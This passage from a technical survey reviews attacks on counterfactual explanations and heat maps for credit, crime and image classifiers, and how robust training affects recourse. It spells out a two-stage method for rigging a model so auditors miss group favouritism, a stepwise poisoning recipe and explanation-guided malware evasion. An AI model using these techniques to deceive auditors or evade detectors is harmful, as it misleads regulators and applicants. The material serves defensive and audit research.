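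The method exploits the way common software searches for counterfactuals, which is to start at the applicant's record and take small steps that improve the search's objective until no small step helps. The search can therefore stop at a counterfactual that isn't the closest one. Suppose the lender also accepts a small pocket of applicants around (0.2, 0), and the lender's score dips between (0, 0) and the pocket. A search from (0, 0) moves away from the dip and ends at (0.6, 0.8), a distance of 1 from (0, 0). If the lender first raises $a$ by 0.1, the search starts on the far side of the dip and ends in the pocket, about 0.2 from (0, 0).

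The owner needs a small change $\delta$, the same for everyone in the favoured group, and a model that responds to it. Training has two stages. In the first, the owner chooses $\delta$ and the model's parameters $\theta$ together to minimise

$$L(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\big[(f(x+\delta) - 1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\big[d(x, x+\delta)\big],$$

where $L$ is the usual training loss, $f$ is the probability of acceptance, and the averages run over refused members of the favoured group. The second term pushes $x + \delta$ into the accepted region, and the third keeps $\delta$ small. In the second stage, the owner keeps $\delta$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

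$$L(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\big[d(x, A(x+\delta))\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{prot}}\big[d(x, A(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{fav}}\big[d(x, A(x))\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $A(x)$ is the counterfactual that a search from $x$ returns and "prot" marks the refused members of the disadvantaged group. The second term makes recourse cheap for the favoured group once the owner has added $\delta$. The third keeps the two costs that an auditor would measure close together.

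The owner also has to know how the counterfactual changes when the parameters change. The search stops where the gradient of its objective is zero, so the owner can calculate the change from the objective's second derivatives without knowing how the search software works.

The researchers manipulated neural networks trained on German Credit, where the favoured group was men, and on Communities and Crime, where the disadvantaged group was communities with a Black majority. The second dataset is used to predict whether an American community has violent crime. The table shows the average cost of recourse for four search methods on this dataset.

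| Search method | Disadvantaged group | Favoured group | Favoured group with $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| A version that changes fewer features | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

With the first method, an auditor would see almost no difference between the groups, while the owner could offer the favoured group recourse at a twentieth of the cost. On German Credit, $\delta$ roughly halved the cost. The manipulated networks were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than unmanipulated ones. In an example with a loan model, changing a man's age by half a year triggered the lower-cost recourse. But for two of the methods on German Credit, the changes made by $\delta$ added up to more than two standard deviations.

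The researchers tried three countermeasures on Communities and Crime. One was to change where the search starts. Starting from the average accepted record barely helped, because the owner could train the model for that search and still cut the cost by a factor of 16.9. Adding random noise to the applicant's record before the search reduced the factor to 1.2. The model rigged for the noisy search was also less accurate than the one rigged for the ordinary search (75.3% compared with 80.9%). An honest lender wouldn't lose this accuracy, because the starting point doesn't affect the decisions of a model trained without regard to it.

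Another countermeasure was to let the search change fewer features. When the researchers cut the number from 99 to 59, the easy route disappeared with little loss of accuracy. They also tried a network with a quarter of the parameters, which was much harder to manipulate, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

An exact search, which always returns the closest counterfactual, would defeat the rigging. The nearby counterfactual found from $x + \delta$ is also a counterfactual for $x$, so an exact search from $x$ would find it or a closer one. The audit would then reveal how close the favoured group's counterfactuals are. Exact searches are slow for neural networks, but an auditor could run strong adversarial attacks from many starting points and keep the closest result. If that result was much closer than the lender's own counterfactual, the auditor would know that the lender's figures were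 wrong, whether because of rigging or a poor search. Auditors may therefore benefit more from research on adversarial attacks than from research on defences.

### A contributor who poisons the training data

Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, studied an attacker who can add records to the training data but has no control over the training. The attacker tries to make recourse more expensive for everyone, for one group or for one person. This takes only the model's decisions and a program that generates counterfactuals. The attacker

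1. collects refused records like those of the people to be harmed, and measures each one's distance from its counterfactual;
2. picks one of them at random, favouring those close to the boundary;
3. computes several different counterfactuals for it;
4. plants new records at these counterfactuals or slightly beyond them, each with the label "refuse";
5. repeats this until there are enough planted records.

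A refused applicant at (0.5, 0.5) has a total of 3.5, and the lender's closest counterfactual is (0.68, 0.74). An attacker goes 20% farther in the same direction and plants a record at (0.716, 0.788), where the total is 5.3, with the label "refuse". Enough of these records will push the boundary outwards when the lender retrains its model. If the threshold rose to 5.3, this applicant would have to move a distance of 0.36 instead of 0.3 to be approved.

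Artelt and colleagues proved that one record on the decision boundary is enough to harm a chosen person if the classifier gives each case the label of the most similar past case. For other models they relied on experiments, attacking linear models, random forests and neural networks on each of three datasets: German Credit, Communities and Crime, and a dataset of diabetes patients.

When the planted records amounted to 10%, the median cost of recourse rose in all nine combinations, both for a service that used DiCE and for one that returned the nearest suitable record in the training data. Methods that look for realistic counterfactuals were more resistant. The prototype method showed a clear effect only at 20%, and FACE, which builds a path through realistic records, only at 40%. Even then, the cost under FACE fell slightly in three of the nine combinations. Raising the cost for one sex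 or race alone usually took more planted records, probably because the groups overlap and a boundary that moves for one also moves for the other. The classifiers also became less accurate as the number of planted records increased, which might alert the lender.

Ten per cent is a lot of records for an outsider to plant. On German Credit it means 80 to 90 false records, each of which has to describe someone who looks creditworthy but defaulted. To plant even one such record with a correct label, a customer would have to take out a loan and default on it. An employee with access to the lender's database, or a company that sells credit data, could add them far more easily.

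The lender might look for the planted records before training. Artelt and colleagues tried two standard outlier detectors, but neither was reliable. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags records that take few splits to separate from the rest. Local Outlier Factor flags records whose surroundings are sparser than their neighbours'. The detectors' flags were often reasonably accurate, but they found a smaller share of the planted records than random flagging at the true poisoning rate, which would find only 10% of them if 10% of the data were poisoned. The attack is designed to make detection difficult, because it creates each planted record by moving a real applicant's record a short way from its position near the boundary.

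Artelt and colleagues didn't test adversarial training, but it would probably help little. The planted records resemble those that adversarial training uses, which are records of refused applicants altered to be closer to acceptance but still labelled "refuse". The training procedure cannot detect that a planted record's label is false, so it trains the classifier to refuse applicants with similar records too.

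Differential privacy limits the influence of training records more directly, but its guarantee weakens as the number of planted records grows. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for one record becomes $\varepsilon = 8$ for 80 records, which barely limits their influence. A lender would do better to check where its records came from.

### A user who games the decision

The classifier receives the same new input whether a customer follows a counterfactual explanation honestly or not. The change is a real improvement if it affects the outcome the classifier predicts, such as repayment. If the change raises only the score, as when a customer closes a nearly empty savings account, the customer has gamed the model.

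In computer security, a person whose input has been flagged has hardly any honest use for a counterfactual explanation. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021), in *Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity*, examined counterfactual explanations of security classifiers as a new means of attack, including for evading detection. An analyst who asks why a detector flagged a program learns which changes would have made it look harmless, and the program's author could use the same explanation to disguise it. The disguised program still does what its author intended, so any evasion achieved this way is gaming the classifier.

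This makes evasion a natural target for adversarial training. The attacker needs a wrong decision, and the defender knows that the correct label is still "malicious" however the attacker disguises the program. The main difficulty is that the changes can be large. Attacks on images make small changes so that people won't notice them, but the author of a malicious program only has to keep it working, and may be able to change it much more. Training against small changes therefore doesn't necessarily protect against evasion by malicious programs.

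In lending, the correct label can change when an applicant's features change. An applicant at (0.6, 0.7) has a total of 4.6 and, within an adversarial training budget of 0.1, can reach (0.66, 0.78), where the total is 5.1. If the applicant forged the new figures, the lender should still refuse, and adversarial training teaches the model to do so. If the applicant really did stay longer in the job and earn more, the lender may be right to accept, but the training still uses the label "refuse". It can't separate gaming from improvement because the data it alters doesn't include that difference. To tell them apart, the lender has to verify documents and choose features that applicants can't easily change without becoming better borrowers.

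### Advice that fails after a small change

A person's record can also be slightly wrong, or change after the lender has given its advice. Suppose a bank promises a loan to an applicant if she saves a certain amount. By the time she has saved it, her employer has cut her weekly hours a little, and the bank rejects her again because of the model's new prediction. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, treat such errors and changes as if an adversary had chosen them. They call recourse robust if the recommended change leads to acceptance for everyone whose record is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the applicant's reported record.

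They prove that the recourse requiring the least effort is never robust under common assumptions, however small $\epsilon$ is. If that change worked for everyone close to the applicant, it would work for someone who started slightly farther back. The applicant could then do slightly less and still succeed, so the original change wouldn't be the one requiring the least effort. The lender's advice to aim for (0.6, 0.8) has this weakness, because if $a$ ends up 0.001 too low, the total is 4.997 and the lender refuses.

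For a linear model, an exact remedy is for the lender to compute its advice as if the threshold were higher by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert$, provided that distance is measured in a straight line and the features don't affect one another. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the threshold used for the advice becomes 5.5 and the advice is (0.66, 0.88), the same as if the lender were preparing for a real rise in the threshold. If one feature influences another, for instance if a fall in income also reduces savings, a single shock changes both, and the method adjusts the threshold accordingly.

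For neural networks, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use a nested search like ROAR's, but their imagined adversary alters the applicant's record instead of the model. When features don't affect one another, they look for the recommended change $u$ that minimises

$$c(u) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(x + \Delta + u)\big),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change, $\Delta$ is the shock to the record and $\ell$ is small when the model accepts. Because the search over $\Delta$ can miss the worst shock, the result carries no guarantee.

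Tests on five datasets about bail, income and credit used Carlini and Wagner's attack to search for the smallest perturbation that would invalidate the recommended recourse. Ordinary recourse failed after perturbations of between a millionth and a hundredth of a standard deviation. In the Adult dataset, a hundredth of a standard deviation in age is about seven weeks. The defence for linear models withstood every perturbation up to the size it was designed for. The defence for neural networks worked for perturbations of up to 0.01, but some of its recommendations failed at 0.1 and 0.5.

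Some classifiers also make robust recourse advice impossible. If a classifier accepts and refuses applicants in alternating stripes, each narrower than the uncertainty about the applicant, everyone is close to an accepted point but nobody can be sure of staying in an accepted stripe. Robust recourse requires at least one accepted point where small changes don't alter the decision. An adversarial defence tries to create such points, so it can help protect the advice.

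Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the training of the classifier:

$$\mu_1 \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \big| f(x + \delta) - \delta \cdot \nabla f(x) - f(x) \big| \; + \; \mu_2 \, \big\lVert m \odot \nabla f(x) \big\rVert.$$

The first penalty comes from an existing adversarial defence and makes the model behave almost linearly near each training record. The second uses $m$ to pick out the features that people can't change, such as age, and penalises the model for relying on them. The weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ set their strengths.

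With both penalties, the share of people for whom the researchers found robust recourse rose by up to 100%. Accuracy fell by at most 3%, and not at all on three of the five datasets. For neural networks, using either penalty alone worked less well. For linear models, the first penalty is always zero, so all of the benefit came from the second. This is evidence that an adversarial defence, the first penalty, can help with recourse, but only as one of two penalties and only for models with curved boundaries. The second penalty could also make gaming easier, because applicants can often fake the same features that they could honestly change.

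### Altered images and misleading heat maps

The broadest test of adversarial training against manipulated explanations concerns images. Hahnemann and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, studied heat maps produced by Grad-CAM. This method takes the activation maps from a network's last convolutional layer, weights each by how strongly it affects the score of the chosen class, and adds them up. The result shows which parts of the image mattered most. An attacker who can alter the image slightly may be able to control the heat map as well as the decision, and the study covered five goals:

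- change the decision but keep the heat map as it was, so that an analyst notices nothing;
- keep the decision but make the heat map show a chosen pattern, here a square;
- keep the decision but make the heat map as different as possible from the original;
- change the decision and make the heat map show the square;
- change the decision and make the heat map as different as possible.

The attacker knew the defended network, could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and searched for the best alteration in 500 steps. Hahnemann and colleagues made the attacks adaptive by tuning them separately for each defended network. All the networks used the small ResNet20 design and classified CIFAR-10 photographs.

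They compared three ordinary forms of adversarial training with defences designed for explanations. PGD-AT is the method of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions, and MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. None of the three uses heat maps during training. Of the dedicated defences, CRC trains the network to give similar heat maps for an image and a randomly altered copy, and ATEX uses alterations at right angles to the gradient. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the attacks that aimed at a square. A heat map counts as forged if it was close enough to the square, with the threshold based on the judgements of seven people.

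| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Heat maps forged when the attacker kept the decision | Heat maps forged when the attacker also attacked the decision | Decisions still correct in the attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 35.1 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| MART | 74.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 38.0 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 30.8 | 22.2 | 3.7 |
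| CRC | 77.2 | 38.4 | 31.1 | 1.3 |

Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated forged heat maps, while the two dedicated defences, ATEX and CRC, still let through between a fifth and two-fifths of them. The pattern was similar for the attacker's other goals. When the attacker kept the decision and tried to change the heat map as much as possible, the average squared difference between the old and new heat maps was 0.329 without a defence, about 0.02 with ordinary adversarial training, 0.098 with ATEX and 0.175 with CRC. When the attacker tried to change the decision and hide this by preserving the heat map, 31% to 38% of decisions stayed correct under ordinary adversarial training, compared with none on the undefended network. Most decisions still changed, so they were much less secure than the heat maps.

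A network could pass these tests by producing the same heat map for every image, but the ordinary methods didn't do this. On unaltered images, their heat maps differed from the original network's by 0.036 to 0.047 on average, far less than the attacks had changed the undefended network's heat maps.

Hahnemann and colleagues also extended each ordinary method to attack the heat map during training and penalise any change in it. The extended versions took about six times as long to train as the ordinary ones and usually protected less. When the attacker left the classifier's decision unchanged, the forged-square attack succeeded on 99.9% of heat maps from the extended version of PGD-AT.

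The extended version of TRADES was an exception. When trained against that attack, it limited forgeries to 0.2% and had 88.1% accuracy on clean images, well above that of ordinary TRADES. But when the attacker also targeted the decision, only 3% of the model's decisions stayed correct. An owner who cares only about the heat map might still prefer this version.

The defender also didn't have to guess the attacker's pattern. Ordinary adversarial training used no pattern, and networks trained against heat maps that highlight the left half of the image also resisted attacks that tried to highlight the right half, and vice versa. These attacks forged at most 1% of heat maps.

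Hahnemann and colleagues report that the techniques reduced accuracy on clean images by 5 to 22 percentage points, with the three ordinary methods losing 12 to 17. They can't explain why ordinary adversarial training works so well here. One possibility is that Grad-CAM depends on the network's activations and gradients at the image itself, and that training a network to keep its output steady near an image also keeps those activations and gradients steady.

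This is the best evidence found so far that adversarial defences carry over to attacks on explanations, but it concerns heat maps, which describe the network at the image itself, whereas a counterfactual lies across the decision boundary. If adversarial training has succeeded for an image, that boundary is farther away than the training budget, so the search for a counterfactual has to leave the region that the training made stable. A small alteration could still send the search to a different counterfactual. The study also used only one explanation method, one small network design and one set of small photographs. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger networks and datasets, but a lender with tabular data would need its own test.

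### Who has to install the defence

Adversarial training is a suitable defence against attacks on inputs because the person who trains the model wants it to withstand them. For example, a bank that wants its heat maps or advice to withstand altered inputs has good reason to train carefully.

An owner who rigs a model chooses its parameters for the opposite purpose. The two-stage training objective has no term for robustness, and the owner does not have to add one. A regulator could require adversarial training, but the owner could comply and then rig the finished model, or show the regulator one model and use another.

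The regulator could instead measure robustness. Rigging places an accepted point close to each refused member of the favoured group, so a small alteration should change many of these people's decisions. On Communities and Crime, the $\delta$ for Wachter and colleagues' method added up to 0.8 standard deviations across 99 features, or less than 0.01 per feature on average. A test with a large enough budget and a strong enough attack should find these points. But models that haven't been rigged also refuse some people close to the boundary, so the regulator would have to compare the groups. It would also need access to the model that actually makes the decisions.

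## What robust training does to the people who need explanations

A lender that trains its model to resist altered inputs also changes the advice it gives to refused applicants. The advice may become too hard to follow to be useful, or the lender may no longer be able to find any. Researchers judge such advice, which they call recourse, by several measures, including cost (how hard it is to follow), validity (the share of people for whom a method finds a counterfactual that gets the desired decision) and plausibility (how closely the counterfactual resembles real records). *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, calls the aims behind these measures "inherently in tension".

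### What a moved boundary costs

Suppose robust training raises the lender's threshold from 5 to 5.5, though it could also lower the threshold or turn the line. The applicant at (0, 0) then has to move 1.1 instead of 1. Nearly everyone else the lender already refused also has to move 0.1 farther, which matters most to people who were close to the line. For an applicant at (0.5, 0.5), the distance rises by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4.

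Validity can change more abruptly. If the lender's software limits its search to 50 steps of 0.02 each, the search can cover a distance of 1, just enough to reach the old boundary from (0, 0). It stops 0.1 short of the new boundary, so the applicant gets no advice even though a counterfactual exists.

### Higher costs and failed searches

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, compared recourse from ordinary and adversarially trained models. For linear models and the SCFE method, they derive a limit on the difference in cost:

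$$\big|\text{cost}_{\text{robust}} - \text{cost}_{\text{ordinary}}\big| \le \lambda\,\frac{2\lVert w\rVert + \Delta}{\lVert w\rVert\,(\lVert w\rVert - \Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = N\eta\big(\lVert x\rVert + \epsilon\sqrt{d}\big).$$

$w$ is the ordinary model's weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly SCFE penalises distance. $\Delta$ is an upper bound on the difference between the two models' weights after $N$ rounds of training with step size $\eta$ and $d$ features. It grows with the training budget $\epsilon$, so stronger training allows a larger difference.

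The limit applies in both directions, so it doesn't show that applicants must change more under robust models. It is also loose, because $\Delta$ is above zero even when $\epsilon$ is zero and the two models are identical. It also contains a mistake, because the formula that Krishna and colleagues use for SCFE's answer has an extra factor of $\lambda$. This makes the limit fall to zero as $\lambda$ falls towards zero, even though SCFE's answers then approach the two models' boundaries, which can lie at different distances from the applicant.

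Another of their theorems gives a condition under which a counterfactual from the ordinary model is at least as likely to be valid as one from the robust model, with validity measured by each model's own probability of acceptance. The proof derives the condition from the conclusion, when it should do the reverse. For example, if the models have a single feature, with weight 1 in the ordinary model and 2 in the robust one, and both counterfactuals are at 1, the condition holds, but the probability is 73% for the ordinary model and 88% for the robust one. The case that robust training harms recourse therefore depends on the experiments.

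Krishna and colleagues trained logistic regressions and small neural networks on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, with eight values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.3. They generated counterfactuals with SCFE, C-CHVAE, Growing Spheres and ROAR. On average, recourse always required larger changes to the input for the robust models, and the gap grew with $\epsilon$ on all three datasets. Deeper or wider networks made little difference on Adult. Validity fell as $\epsilon$ grew, and on average it reached zero once $\epsilon$ exceeded 0.2. The paper presents these results as graphs, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

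These are strong defences. If the budget limits the change to each feature, an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 lets an attacker shift an applicant's total at the lender by 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 7.

Krishna and colleagues measured validity "under resource constraints" that they don't specify, so a validity of zero may mean that the search stopped too early, as in the 50-step example, rather than that nobody could have got a better decision. They argue that robust models make the search need more computation. Stopping too early is a likely explanation for logistic regression, because a formula gives the closest counterfactual for any straight boundary. Limits on the features could also be responsible.

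Alternatively, the strongest training may have produced models that refuse almost everyone. The graphs of accuracy under attack don't rule this out, because a model that put everyone in the Adult data in the lower income class would give the same decision under any attack and be right about 76% of the time. A lender can run a search for longer if it was too short, but it can't give useful recourse from a model that refuses everyone.

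### A separate strength for each person

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same budget for every record. Suppose the training data include an applicant at (0.6, 0.7) who didn't repay. The lender's decision boundary is 0.08 away, and training with a budget of 0.1 is meant to move the boundary to at least 0.1 away. Where the training succeeds, it removes all recourse that requires a change smaller than the budget.

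Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, tested two methods that avoid a fixed budget. Instance-adaptive training gives each record $i$ its own budget $\epsilon_i$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon_i} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

After each round, the procedure raises the budget $\epsilon_i$ if the attack on that record failed and lowers it if the attack succeeded. The budget for the applicant at (0.6, 0.7) would settle near 0.08 if the line did not move, while an applicant at (0, 0) could have a much larger one.

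Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) instead estimates the distance $d_i$ from each correctly classified record to the boundary, and minimises

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \max(0,\, d_{\max} - d_i) \; + \; \beta \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} L(\theta, x_j, y_j).$$

It pushes the decision boundary away from correctly classified records that are closer than $d_{\max}$, but not from those farther away. For misclassified records, it uses the ordinary loss with weight $\beta$.

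On each of the Adult, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit datasets, Hardy and colleagues trained one ordinary network, one with each instance-adaptive method, and four with fixed budgets from 0.05 to 0.2. They then used SCFE, C-CHVAE and Growing Spheres to generate counterfactuals for 1,000 refused people. The counterfactuals required smaller changes under adaptive training than under fixed budgets, and MMA required hardly more change than the ordinary network. The share of people who could succeed by changing each feature by less than 0.05 was also similar for MMA and ordinary training.

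MMA also kept its accuracy on unaltered records. On Adult and HELOC, instance-adaptive training lost about as much accuracy as training with a fixed budget between 0.05 and 0.1. The paper's title therefore describes MMA better than it describes instance-adaptive training.

The two studies are compatible. Both found that training with fixed budgets makes recourse require larger changes, and Krishna and colleagues didn't test adaptive budgets. The only dataset the studies have in common is Adult, and Hardy and colleagues removed its categorical features. Hardy and colleagues didn't report how often a search failed, so their results don't establish whether adaptive training avoids the fall in validity.

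Training with a fixed budget protected better than MMA against attacks within that budget, but its protection weakened quickly against larger attacks, while MMA's smaller benefit was steadier. Hardy and colleagues found it unintuitive that MMA could add robustness with almost no disadvantage to applicants, and there is reason to be cautious about this result. An attack of a given size can succeed only if the boundary is closer than that, so a network that resists more attacks should leave more people farther from its boundary. Yet the distances they estimated for MMA closely match those for the ordinary network.

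One possible explanation is that accepted people gained most of the extra distance, which recourse costs would not reflect because they are measured only for refused people. Such a gain would be good for applicants but of little use against forgers, who start from a refusal.

### Whether the advice is right

A counterfactual that requires only small changes is no help if the person who follows it is refused again. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) considers a bank where a model scores applications but human experts make the final decision, because EU law restricts fully automated decisions. The paper calls recourse non-adversarial if the changed record $x'$ is close to the original, changes the model's decision, and receives a correct decision, meaning $f(x') = y(x')$, where $f$ is the model's decision and $y$ is the experts' judgement.

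Suppose the lender's model accepts a total of 5, but its experts require 5.5. The applicant at (0, 0) follows the advice and reaches (0.6, 0.8), but the experts refuse her. Leemann and colleagues simulate retries by making the change 10% longer each time, up to five times. The first retry takes this applicant to (0.66, 0.88), where the experts accept her. A model with a threshold of 5.5 would have given this advice at the start, so the extra 0.1 is a change she had to make anyway. If the experts accepted at 5, the extra 0.1 would be wasted effort.

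Leemann and colleagues ran experiments on law-school admissions data, German Credit, HELOC and COMPAS. They simulated experts by taking a vote of the five past cases most similar on selected features. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 clearly increased the share of non-adversarial recourse on the admissions data. The benefit was smaller on the other datasets, but still visible for most methods.

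Lower accuracy also made recourse harder. Flipping a quarter of the training labels reduced the accuracy of logistic regressions by only 1.5% to 5%, but people needed more retries to get a correct acceptance. How the search weighted features made little difference. Adversarial attacks often worked well as recourse methods. Projected gradient descent and the counterfactual method DiCE usually produced the most non-adversarial recourse, and DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack often did better than SCFE, another counterfactual method.

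The attacks also required larger changes, as did non-adversarial recourse in general, so part of the benefit of adversarial training may come from the greater distance alone. A lender could get that part of the benefit without robust training by telling everyone to make changes 10% larger than the model requires.

The advice can also be checked for plausibility. In the Delft bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) measured the average distance from each counterfactual to the 100 nearest real records in the target class, where a lower figure means a more plausible counterfactual. In one test the search for a counterfactual stopped as soon as it crossed the decision boundary, and in another it continued until the model's loss for the target class had almost stopped changing. The table shows the results on California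 Housing, with accuracies in per cent.

| Training budget | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy under attack | Distance to real records, at the boundary | Distance to real records, beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 21.7 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| 0.05 | 84.0 | 35.0 | 1.39 | 2.63 |
| 0.10 | 81.0 | 57.2 | 1.22 | 2.88 |
| 0.30 | 77.1 | 64.7 | 1.20 | 2.76 |

Robust training made counterfactuals at the boundary up to 29% closer to real records, and most of this gain came with a budget of 0.1. But counterfactuals farther inside the target class became less plausible. Senthilkumar suggests that the training moved the region where the model is most confident away from the data.

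On MNIST, robust models did better in both tests, especially beyond the boundary, where the score fell from 0.390 to 0.221 with the largest budget (lower is better). The MNIST scores use a measure of image similarity, so they aren't comparable with the housing figures. The difference between the two sets of results matters to a lender that wants to hide its boundary by recommending points deep in the accepted region. The MNIST results suggest that a robust model makes such advice more realistic, but the housing results suggest that it makes the advice less realistic.

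### Training the model to give better counterfactuals

Counterfactual training, the method of Altmeyer and colleagues that uses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples, aims for robustness and plausibility together. For each counterfactual, the training uses a real record $x^+$ from the target class, the finished counterfactual $x'_{\text{CE}}$, and the unfinished one $x'_{\text{AE}}$ with its original label $y_0$. It minimises

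$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda_{\text{div}}\big[E(x^+) - E(x'_{\text{CE}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\, L(\theta, x'_{\text{AE}}, y_0) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\big[E(x^+)^2 + E(x'_{\text{CE}})^2\big],$$

averaged over the records and counterfactuals. $E$ is called the energy, and equals minus the network's raw score for the target class.

The first term is the usual loss on training records. The term with $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ raises the network's score for real members of the target class and lowers it for counterfactuals, and the two effects balance once the counterfactuals resemble real members. The term with $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ penalises the network if a small step towards the other class changes its decision. The term with $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the scores small, because the network could otherwise reduce the $\lambda_{\text{div}}$ term without limit by making the scores ever larger.

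Suppose the lender used this method with a linear model, and compared the counterfactual (0.6, 0.8) with a real accepted applicant at (0.9, 0.9). The gradient of $E(x^+) - E(x'_{\text{CE}})$ with respect to the two weights for acceptance is

$$x'_{\text{CE}} - x^+ = (-0.3, -0.1).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so this term raises the weight on $a$ three times as much as the weight on $b$. The counterfactual falls farther short of the real applicant on $a$, and future searches will tend to change $a$ more.

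If applicants can't change $a$, the method treats the real applicant's $a$ as equal to the counterfactual's. The gradient becomes (0, −0.1), so the term no longer pushes the model to rely on $a$. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a linear model relatively less sensitive to the fixed feature, under certain assumptions about the data.

The table compares the full method with ordinary training on the four real tabular datasets. Each figure is a percentage change, and a fall is an improvement.

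| Dataset | Distance to real members of the target class | Cost, all features free | Cost, age fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | +5 | −4 |
| California Housing | −11 | +33 | −44 |
| Credit-card customers | −10 | −27 | +18 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11 | +22 | −66 |

None of the changes shown for Adult is statistically significant. A stricter measure of plausibility, which compares the counterfactuals as a group with the real records as a group, improved by 25% to 63% on all four datasets. Accuracy on unaltered records fell substantially only on Give Me Some Credit.

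Robust training has a mixed effect on how much people must change to get a different decision. When all features were free to change, the required changes grew on five of the nine datasets in Altmeyer and colleagues' figures, although they write that the changes shrank on most. The results with age fixed are more useful to applicants, who can't change their age, and they show large reductions on two datasets.

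These costs leave out failed searches, which made up more than a quarter of all searches on the credit-card data. If searches failed mostly for people who needed the largest changes, leaving them out explains part of the 27% reduction in cost on that dataset. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that a valid counterfactual is no use anyway to someone who can't make the change. They also warn that a model's owner could make it rely on features that are harder for some groups to change, such as education.

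### When robustness and recourse conflict

A refused applicant's distance to the decision boundary determines both how much an honest person must change and how much a forger must falsify. Training that increases this distance increases both, so robustness conflicts with recourse wherever the smaller change would be a real improvement. If the applicant at (0.6, 0.7) would in fact repay after reaching a total of 5, any training that requires a higher total gives her extra work to guard against other people's forgeries.

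The lender's and applicant's interests align when a small change would get the model to approve a loan without making repayment more likely, as when a customer closes a nearly empty savings account. Removing that option increases the average change that explanations require and can lower their validity, but it spares the lender a bad loan and the applicant a debt she can't repay.

The rise in cost that Krishna and colleagues found could come from either kind of route, so it doesn't alone show that applicants were worse off. To find out, researchers would have to compare the cost of recourse that leads to a correct decision, before and after robust training. Leemann and colleagues come closest to this, but they used simulated experts. Data on what happened to people who followed such advice would be far more convincing.

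Whether more plausible counterfactuals give an attacker more information depends on the attack. If the attacker wants to copy the classifier, a realistic counterfactual may reveal less about where the decision boundary is because it lies well beyond it, as the results with C-CHVAE suggested. But it also gives realistic records to a competitor that has none. For a rival lender with its own customer data, the difficulty of locating the boundary probably matters more than the extra records.

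Explainers such as C-CHVAE and NICE use training records to make counterfactuals plausible, which can expose those records to membership inference. Counterfactual training builds plausibility into the model, so the lender can use an explainer that doesn't need the training data. But it also raises the model's scores for individual real records and keeps its decisions stable around others, and that kind of stability is how adversarial training leaks membership. Altmeyer and colleagues didn't test their models against copying or membership inference. A simple first test would be to run the distance attack on two networks trained on the same data, one with their method and one with ordinary training.

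## How attacks and defences are measured

To compare attacks on two networks, researchers need a measure of how well each attack worked. Each of the usual measures can badly understate or overstate how dangerous an attack is.

### Measuring a copy

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, define the fidelity of a surrogate $\hat h$ to a target $h$ on $N$ test inputs as

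$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat h(x_i) = h(x_i)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two decisions match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy compares the surrogate with the correct answers instead. If the lender's model and the copy are each right about 90% of applicants but wrong about different people, they agree on only 80%.

High fidelity may only reflect class sizes. If a lender refuses 75% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 75% without having learned anything. Reporting fidelity separately for each class exposes this, because the surrogate scores 100% on refused applicants and 0% on accepted ones, an average of 50%.

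Fidelity also depends on where the test inputs come from. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are always equal among the lender's real applicants. Then a copy that ignores $b$ and accepts anyone whose $a$ is at least 5/7 agrees with the lender about every real applicant. On inputs drawn uniformly from the whole square, its fidelity is only 77%, lower than the 83% for a surrogate that refuses everyone. Realistic inputs are the better test when the attacker is a competitor who wants to lend to similar people. To check whether an attacker has recovered the whole rule, Oksuz and colleagues prefer uniform inputs, which are better for that purpose because a realistic test set can miss whole branches of a decision tree. With many features, though, most uniform inputs describe people who could not exist.

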